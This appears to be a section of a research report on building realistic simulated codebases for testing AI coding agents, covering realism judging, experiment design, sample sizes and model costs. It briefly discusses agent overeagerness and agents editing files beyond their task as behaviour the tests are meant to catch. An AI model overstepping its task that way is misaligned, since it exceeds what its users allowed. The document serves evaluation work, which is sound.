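Real transcripts don't always win half of their comparisons with other real transcripts. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, compared ten real coding sessions with 30 others, and the ten won 43% of the time. Audits that continued these sessions from the middle won 42%, and audits that an auditor built from scratch won 29%. The audits built from scratch therefore scored 14 points below real sessions, whereas comparing them with 50% would put the gap at 21 points.

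### Consequences for testing codebases

A judge can compare two repositories in the same way as two transcripts, but the tester should show every pair in both orders. Suppose simulated repositories win 50 of 100 comparisons when shown second and 10 of the same 100 when shown first. The average win rate is 30%, but the judge changed its verdict on at least 40 pairs. The tester should also report the number of changed verdicts, because a judge that mostly picks whichever repository is shown second can produce a high average.

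The judge also needs to compare human repositories with each other. The average win rate in these comparisons is always 50%, because one of the two has to win, but some repositories will win much less often than others. A simulated repository is convincing if its win rate against the human ones falls within the range of win rates they have against each other.

Famous projects make poor controls because the judge may recognise them. The tester can disguise them, as Chen and colleagues did with SWE-bench, but should then disguise the simulated repositories the same way, or the judge will be able to pick out the human ones by their disguise.

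The tester should start without any test task, so that the verdict depends on the code, and can add one later to see whether it makes the repository less believable. At least one judge should come from a different model family than the simulated developers. In Lim and Neo's study, the auditor and the judge were the same DeepSeek model, and audits of another DeepSeek model were slightly less convincing than the rest. They suspect the shared family may be the reason.

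The judge's reasons are useful because they can point to small mistakes. In one of Lim and Neo's audits, the output of the model Kimi K3 noted that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". Once somebody notices this kind of mistake, a builder can fix it throughout the repository.

### Simulated companies

No published study seems to have compared one-shot code with code from a simulated team on either kind of test. Donato and colleagues came close by comparing a single model with agents in different roles, but they measured similarity to particular human programs rather than whether the code looked organic.

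Several projects simulate whole companies, and one might expect them to include such a comparison. *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) is a detailed example. A program with fixed rules determines facts such as who is on call, when a system fails and who resigns. Language models write the text and propose daily plans, which the program can reject. A 60-day simulation produced 3,158 chat threads, 328 tickets and 53 pull requests with review comments. The list of outputs includes no source code, so the reviews apparently discuss code changes that do not exist.

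Flynt tested whether the text agreed with the recorded facts in ten incidents. The text agreed far more often than text from language models that passed the facts on to each other, because those models also passed on anything they had made up. The test measures only consistency, so text could pass it without looking real.

A codebase simulation could still use several techniques from OrgForge. In OrgForge, when an engineer leaves, the parts of the system that only they understood become a knowledge gap, which closes slowly as colleagues document or repair those parts. Each employee has a separate clock, so a reply is never timestamped earlier than the message it answers. The planning prompt states that the company existed before the simulation started, which stops the models from treating every system as new. The same instruction would help in a simulation that begins with imported code.

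Other generators also leave out the code. *SynthCorp* (2026) schedules business events on a calendar and produces tables and memos. In its example, a coffee shop changes its menu on the third day and nobody fills in the new column for earlier sales, so the data has an irregularity with a clear cause. *Multi-Agent Simulation for Generating Synthetic Datasets of Organizational Artifacts* (Bernico, Chen and colleagues, 2026) outlines a similar system that produces emails and documents.

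*The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026) describes a different approach, in which teams of four to six professionals work for fictional companies. Each team spends one to three weeks on a made-up product while software records its chats, commits and code reviews. Such a team would be a good control if it built the same product as the simulated developers, but a few weeks is too short for code to build up the way it does over years.

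### The missing experiment

An experiment could build the same product in four ways, each adding one part of the simulation:

| Version | Method |
|---|---|
| One-shot | One model receives all the requirements at once |
| Staged | The same requirements arrive one at a time, in a new session each |
| Staged with fixes | Hidden tests find bugs, reports arrive after a delay, and some events are refactorings |
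| Staged with fixes and personas | Several developers with different models, rules and views of the code share the work |

The version with personas uses several models, so the other versions should use each of them equally often. Otherwise, a difference could come from the models instead of the personas.

A useful fifth version would be the one-shot program with flaws inserted by hand. If judges find it as convincing as the version with personas, simulating the history is unnecessary for tests that only show the current files.

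The versions will be hard to keep equal in size. The staged ones will probably be longer, because agents tend to duplicate code when they extend it, and trimming them would remove part of what the experiment tests. The versions should therefore meet the same requirements, and the judges should see excerpts of equal length. Lim and Neo also shortened their transcripts to equal lengths as a check, and the results barely changed.

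The controls could be 30 human repositories of similar size, age and purpose. As in the authorship check, they should ideally come from before mid-2021, but models may have memorised public code from that time. Private code would avoid this problem if its owners agreed to its use, and disguised public code is the next best option.

The judges should not know how each codebase was built. In the first round, they should see only the current files, because the one-shot version's single commit would identify it. In a second round, they can compare the staged versions with the human repositories, including the commit logs. A few experienced developers should judge a sample of the same pairs, to check whether the models' verdicts agree with theirs.

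The sample size depends on the number of codebases, not the number of verdicts. Lim and Neo produced nine audits from each of ten real sessions, and 92% of the variation in win rates was between sessions. A standard correction for such clusters gives 90 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.92) ≈ 11, so the 90 audits carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. Similarly, building one billing system for each of the four versions and judging each system thousands of times would mostly measure the peculiarities of those four systems.

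Lim and Neo's results also allow a rough estimate of the number of codebases needed. Their 90 audits built from scratch had an average win rate of 0.290 ± 0.018. If the second number is a standard error, individual audits had a standard deviation of 0.018 × √90, or about 0.17. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points between two versions, the experiment needs:

```
n = 2 × (2.39 + 0.84)² × 0.17² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 27
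```

The 0.84 stands for the 80% chance, and the 2.39 for a significance level of 5% divided among three comparisons, each between one version and the next. The experiment would therefore need 27 products, each built in all four ways, or 108 codebases in total. Comparing each codebase with 30 human repositories in both orders would take 6,480 verdicts per judge. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 61 products. Comparing versions of the same product may reduce these numbers, because some products are probably easier to make convincing than others. Whole codebases may also vary more or less than audit transcripts, so a small pilot should come first.

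The researchers should apply the distribution measures to the same codebases. If the staged version has a realistic amount of duplication but judges still recognise it easily, they are noticing some other difference, and their reasons may show what it is.

Finally, a coding agent should receive the same ordinary task in every version, such as fixing a bug in a module near a file that contains a password. If the agent behaves the same in the one-shot repository as in the version with personas, the one-shot repository may be good enough for that test, even if a judge can easily recognise it.

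## What a simulated history costs to run

At three changes a week, the billing system would reach 500 changes after a little over three simulated years. Model charges for that history could range from about $70 to several thousand dollars, depending mostly on which model writes the code.

### A formula for the bill

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of one. They set one price for input, which the model reads, and a higher one for output, which it writes. They charge much less for cached input, meaning text at the start of a request that they have processed recently. The cost of a history is then:

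```
C = Σ aᵢ × (uᵢ·P_u + kᵢ·P_k + oᵢ·P_o + tᵢ + rᵢ) + H
```

The sum runs over all scheduled changes. For change i, aᵢ is the number of attempts, including rejected ones, and uᵢ, kᵢ and oᵢ are the uncached input, cached input and output tokens per attempt. Each P is the price of the matching type of token. tᵢ is the cost of running the tests, rᵢ is the cost of review, and H is the cost of human checking over the whole project. Agents that write events, hidden tests or bug reports add token costs of the same form.

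The C compiler that agents built with EvoX Genesis is a good example, because Huang and colleagues recorded each kind of token. The total was $44.38, which fits these prices per million tokens almost exactly:

| | Tokens (millions) | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 108.3 | $0.14 | $15.16 |
| Cached input | 4,026.3 | $0.0028 | $11.27 |
| Output | 64.1 | $0.28 | $17.95 |

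The prices are inferred from the total, and other combinations could produce it too. If these prices are right, the same work would have cost about $597 without the discount for cached input.

### Why reading grows with the codebase

An agent's input is so large because a model remembers nothing between requests. Each time the agent runs a command, its software sends the whole conversation again. Suppose a session starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each of 100 requests adds another 200. The total input is:

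```
100 × 10,000 + 200 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) ≈ 2 million tokens
```

If the agent has to read 20,000 more tokens of old code before it can start, the total doubles to about 4 million tokens. The amount of old code to read also increases as the project grows. If every developer read the whole repository, each change would involve reading all the earlier ones, so a history twice as long would need about four times as much reading.

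Orlanski and colleagues measured this growth in SlopCodeBench. The average cost per checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2 from the start of a problem to the end, while the share of lines that changed fell from 97.4% to 29.5%. Of the code measures they compared, the number of lines had the strongest correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.50). Erosion had a correlation of only 0.17, so a messy codebase may not cost much more to extend than a tidy one of the same size.

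Limiting what each developer sees is the most useful restriction in a simulation because it saves money and allows misunderstandings. Caching helps most when the requests in a session start with the same text. Developers can also share cached text if they use the same model and their prompts begin with the project's conventions, followed by the persona.

Summaries replace a long conversation or a large directory with a few paragraphs. In the compiler run, Genesis compressed an agent's conversation once it reached 150,000 tokens. The agents also worked in limited parts of the repository, with notes on each directory. The average session used about 3.4 million tokens in the first phase and 4.4 million in the second, when the codebase was much larger, but the cost stayed at 4.4 cents. A larger share of cached input would explain this, but the work also changed from building the compiler to improving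 it.

### What existing projects paid

SlopCodeBench, where each agent extends its own code, has the measurements closest to a simulated history. The last two columns show what 500 successive changes would take at the same averages.

| Model | Cost per checkpoint | Minutes per checkpoint | Cost of 500 | Hours for 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Spark | $0.20 | 2.4 | $100 | 20 |
| Composer 2 | $0.44 | 8.8 | $220 | 73 |
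| GPT-5.4 | $0.72 | 8.0 | $360 | 67 |
| GLM 5.1 | $1.47 | 31.4 | $735 | 262 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.51 | 6.0 | $755 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | $2.17 | 6.8 | $1,085 | 57 |
| Opus 4.6 | $3.17 | 13.1 | $1,585 | 109 |

The prompts that asked for cleaner code raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%, so messier code is slightly cheaper to generate, at least with these models.

At Genesis's average of 13.6 cents per main-line commit, a 500-commit history would cost about $68. Running 500 sessions would cost just $22, but many of Genesis's sessions planned or reviewed work, and its 1,019 sessions produced only 327 main-line commits.

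Most of the cost gap between Genesis and SlopCodeBench comes from token prices. A Genesis session used about 4.1 million tokens on average. In SlopCodeBench, the average checkpoint used between 1.9 million tokens with Composer 2 and 5.8 million with Kimi K2.6. A 500-change history should therefore use roughly one to three billion tokens, most of them cached input.

Donato and colleagues measured something different, the cost of generating a whole project from its requirements with GPT-5:

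| Size of the original project | Single model | Roles in sequence | Roles with repeated assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 17 min, 38,000 tokens, $0.20 | 52 min, 133,000 tokens, $0.71 | 42 min, 104,000 tokens, $0.56 |
| Simple | 22 min, 49,000 tokens, $0.26 | 68 min, 189,000 tokens, $1.01 | 69 min, 156,000 tokens, $0.83 |
| Moderate | 21 min, 46,000 tokens, $0.25 | 72 min, 211,000 tokens, $1.13 | 73 min, 159,000 tokens, $0.85 |
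| Complex | 24 min, 53,000 tokens, $0.28 | 108 min, 263,000 tokens, $1.40 | 76 min, 197,000 tokens, $1.05 |

Dividing the work among roles cost about three to five times as much as using a single model. All the projects look cheap because the output was small and unfinished. No workflow averaged much more than 3,000 lines, and between 57% and 81% of the classes did not compile. The agents also never ran the code, so they avoided the long cycles of testing and repair that use many tokens elsewhere.

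The figures in *Understanding by Reconstruction* look even lower, at about 4 billion tokens for some 300,000 repositories, or around 13,000 each. Genesis used slightly more than that total on one compiler. However, the 4 billion counts only the finished dataset and leaves out what the models read or discarded while producing it. The real code also replaced whatever the models wrote, so no tokens were needed to get the models' versions working.

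### Five hundred changes with a current model

The SlopCodeBench estimates of $755 for GPT-5.5 and $1,585 for Opus 4.6 leave out retries and any growth beyond the benchmark's short problems. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover what the specification states or shows, at 66.8% of checkpoints. If a simulation accepted only changes that passed these tests, and each retry had the same chance of success, it would need an average of 1.5 attempts per change, raising the $755 to about $1,130. The cost could be higher because an agent that has failed once is probably more likely to fail again, or lower because ordinary changes are easier than the benchmark's. The Genesis figures already include failed sessions and growth, so adding them again would count them twice.

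For newer models, Herbold gives estimated prices per task but no measurements. He assumes that a feature takes 100 tool calls, 2 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens, and that a bug fix takes 25 calls, 400,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. At the prices he used, a feature costs $2.28 and a bug fix $0.54 with Claude Sonnet 5, $3.80 and $0.90 with Opus 5, and $7.60 and $1.80 with Fable 5. He assumes a refactoring costs as much as a feature, and a code review or a test as much as a bug fix.

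The estimate below uses the billing schedule's mix of events, treats outside changes as features and assumes that reviewers reject one attempt in five:

| | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 features, refactorings and outside changes | $798 | $1,330 | $2,660 |
| 150 bug fixes | $81 | $135 | $270 |
| 125 rejected attempts | $220 | $366 | $733 |
| Review of all 625 attempts | $338 | $563 | $1,125 |
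| A hidden test for each of 250 features | $135 | $225 | $450 |
| Total, rounded | $1,570 | $2,620 | $5,240 |

Pricing the compiler's tokens at Opus 5 rates gives a rough check. Herbold's assumed cost of $3.80 per feature would fit prices of $5 per million uncached input tokens, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output, if 80% of the input were cached. At those prices, the compiler would have cost about $4,160, or $4.08 per session, instead of $44. The cost per session is close to Herbold's figure, although different models would not use the same number of tokens for the same work.

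A builder should estimate the cost of a full run beforehand by simulating 20 or 30 changes, recording the tokens used and applying current prices. Many commits in a real project are small, so a cheap model could write the typo fixes and version updates while a stronger one writes the difficult features.

Human checking can cost as much as the model. Herbold's middle salary of $150,000 a year is about $72 an hour. At that rate, spending five minutes on each of the 500 changes would take about 42 hours and cost about $3,000. Checking a random tenth of them would cost about $300.

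### Time and old versions

If each change has to wait for the previous one, 500 changes take between 20 and 262 hours at the speeds in SlopCodeBench, not counting retries and review. Genesis saved time by running agents in parallel. Its sessions added up to 666 hours but took 123 hours of real time, although the total may include time that managers spent waiting for other agents.

Simulated developers can also work in parallel when their tasks don't depend on each other, as often happens in real projects, and this produces some realistic merge problems. The longest chain of dependent changes still sets a minimum time for the run. Running several histories at once doesn't shorten any one of them, but five can finish in about the same time as one if the provider's usage limits allow it.

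Running the hidden tests after every commit also takes time. If each run takes two minutes, 500 runs take about 17 hours, though the next developer can start before a run finishes.

Old versions need to stay buildable only if the tester plans to use them. Rebuilding one later can be slow and uncertain, as the low success rates for old Java commits suggest. A simulation builds each version before accepting it, so it can save the working environment then, including copies of all packages. Most commits don't change dependencies, so they can share an environment. If the dependencies change 20 times in 500 commits, about 20 saved environments are enough.

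### How much quality assurance a test codebase needs

Herbold's cheapest teams spend an average of 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs: 33% on security audits, 24% on code review and 4% on tests. That is more than twice the 28% they spend on implementing features.

How to divide spending between writing and auditing changes depends on what bugs cost when they reach users. Herbold assumes that a major bug costs $25,000 and a security bug $48,000 even in a simple web application, and $7 million and $120 million in a safety-critical system. A test codebase has no users, so most of its bugs cost nothing, and the simulation needs some of them for its bug reports. At Herbold's price of $9 per audit with Opus 5, auditing all 500 changes would cost $4,500, about three times as much as writing them.

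Some bugs still matter. A fault that stops the program from starting blocks every later developer, and a broken feature can invalidate events that depend on it. An unknown bug can also spoil a test. Suppose a tester is checking whether an agent stays within its task, and the agent edits a second file because that file contains a real fault. The tester may then record a sensible repair as misconduct.

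For a test codebase, a good record of the bugs therefore matters more than having few of them. Hidden tests, which take only a small part of Herbold's budget, provide much of that record. Code review helps keep changes within scope and reject the worst ones, but reviewers don't need to find every fault. The builder can reserve thorough audits for the versions that will serve as tests, and also check those for real credentials or unsafe packages.

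### Using past versions as separate scenarios

A finished history contains 500 versions of the same project, and each can be the starting point for a test scenario. Simulating the whole history with Opus 5, with a person checking one change in ten, costs about $2,900. That pays for only one scenario if the tester uses just the last version, but using 50 versions lowers the cost to $58 per scenario, plus the work of writing the tasks.

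Each scenario must contain only the commits up to its date. Otherwise, an agent that starts from version 200 could search the repository for version 230 and find the answer to its task.

The 50 scenarios provide less information than 50 separate projects because they share developers, conventions and much of their code. If an agent recognises one version as artificial, it will probably recognise the others. The correction for clusters used earlier for Lim and Neo's audits gives an idea of the loss:

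```
effective number = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
```

m is the number of scenarios from one history, and ρ is how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, 50 scenarios from one history give about as much information as two independent ones, and adding more from the same history barely helps. If ρ is 0.1, they give about as much as 8.5. The value of ρ depends on what the test measures, and neighbouring versions are probably more alike than distant ones.

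Several short histories can provide more independent evidence than one long history with the same total number of changes. Ten scenarios from each of five 100-change projects provide about as much evidence as nine independent scenarios when ρ is 0.5. Short histories should also cost slightly less to run because the codebases stay smaller, but 100 changes leave less time for old decisions to cause trouble.

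Branching is a compromise. The builder could simulate 250 changes, copy the repository five times and continue each copy for another 50 changes with different developers and events. This also takes 500 changes and produces five different repositories that share their first 250. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they let two models continue the same compiler. The results will still be related, so the tester should report how many histories the scenarios came from.

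### Cheaper ways to get a codebase

Generating a codebase in one shot costs far less than simulating its history. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, a 20,000-line program has about 200,000 tokens, which would cost $5 to write at the output price inferred for Opus 5. Reading, reasoning and debugging could multiply this several times, but the total would probably stay in the tens of dollars. An afternoon of adding flaws by hand would cost about $290 at Herbold's middle salary, roughly the same as having Opus 5 write 100 simulated changes.

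Adapting an open-source project is probably also cheaper than simulation, because the code and its irregularities already exist. The main work is finding a suitable project, checking its licence, disguising it and making sure it still works. A script can rename a class throughout the history, and a language model can reword comments and commit messages. This is harder if the tester needs many old versions, because the disguise must be consistent across them and each may need its own environment.

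Simulation is worth the extra cost when no public project fits, when the tester needs to control what happened and when, or when the test lets the agent examine the history. Even then, starting from an imported one-shot version saves most of the money. Simulating 100 changes instead of 500 lowers the Opus 5 estimate from $2,620 to about $520, plus the cost of the first version.
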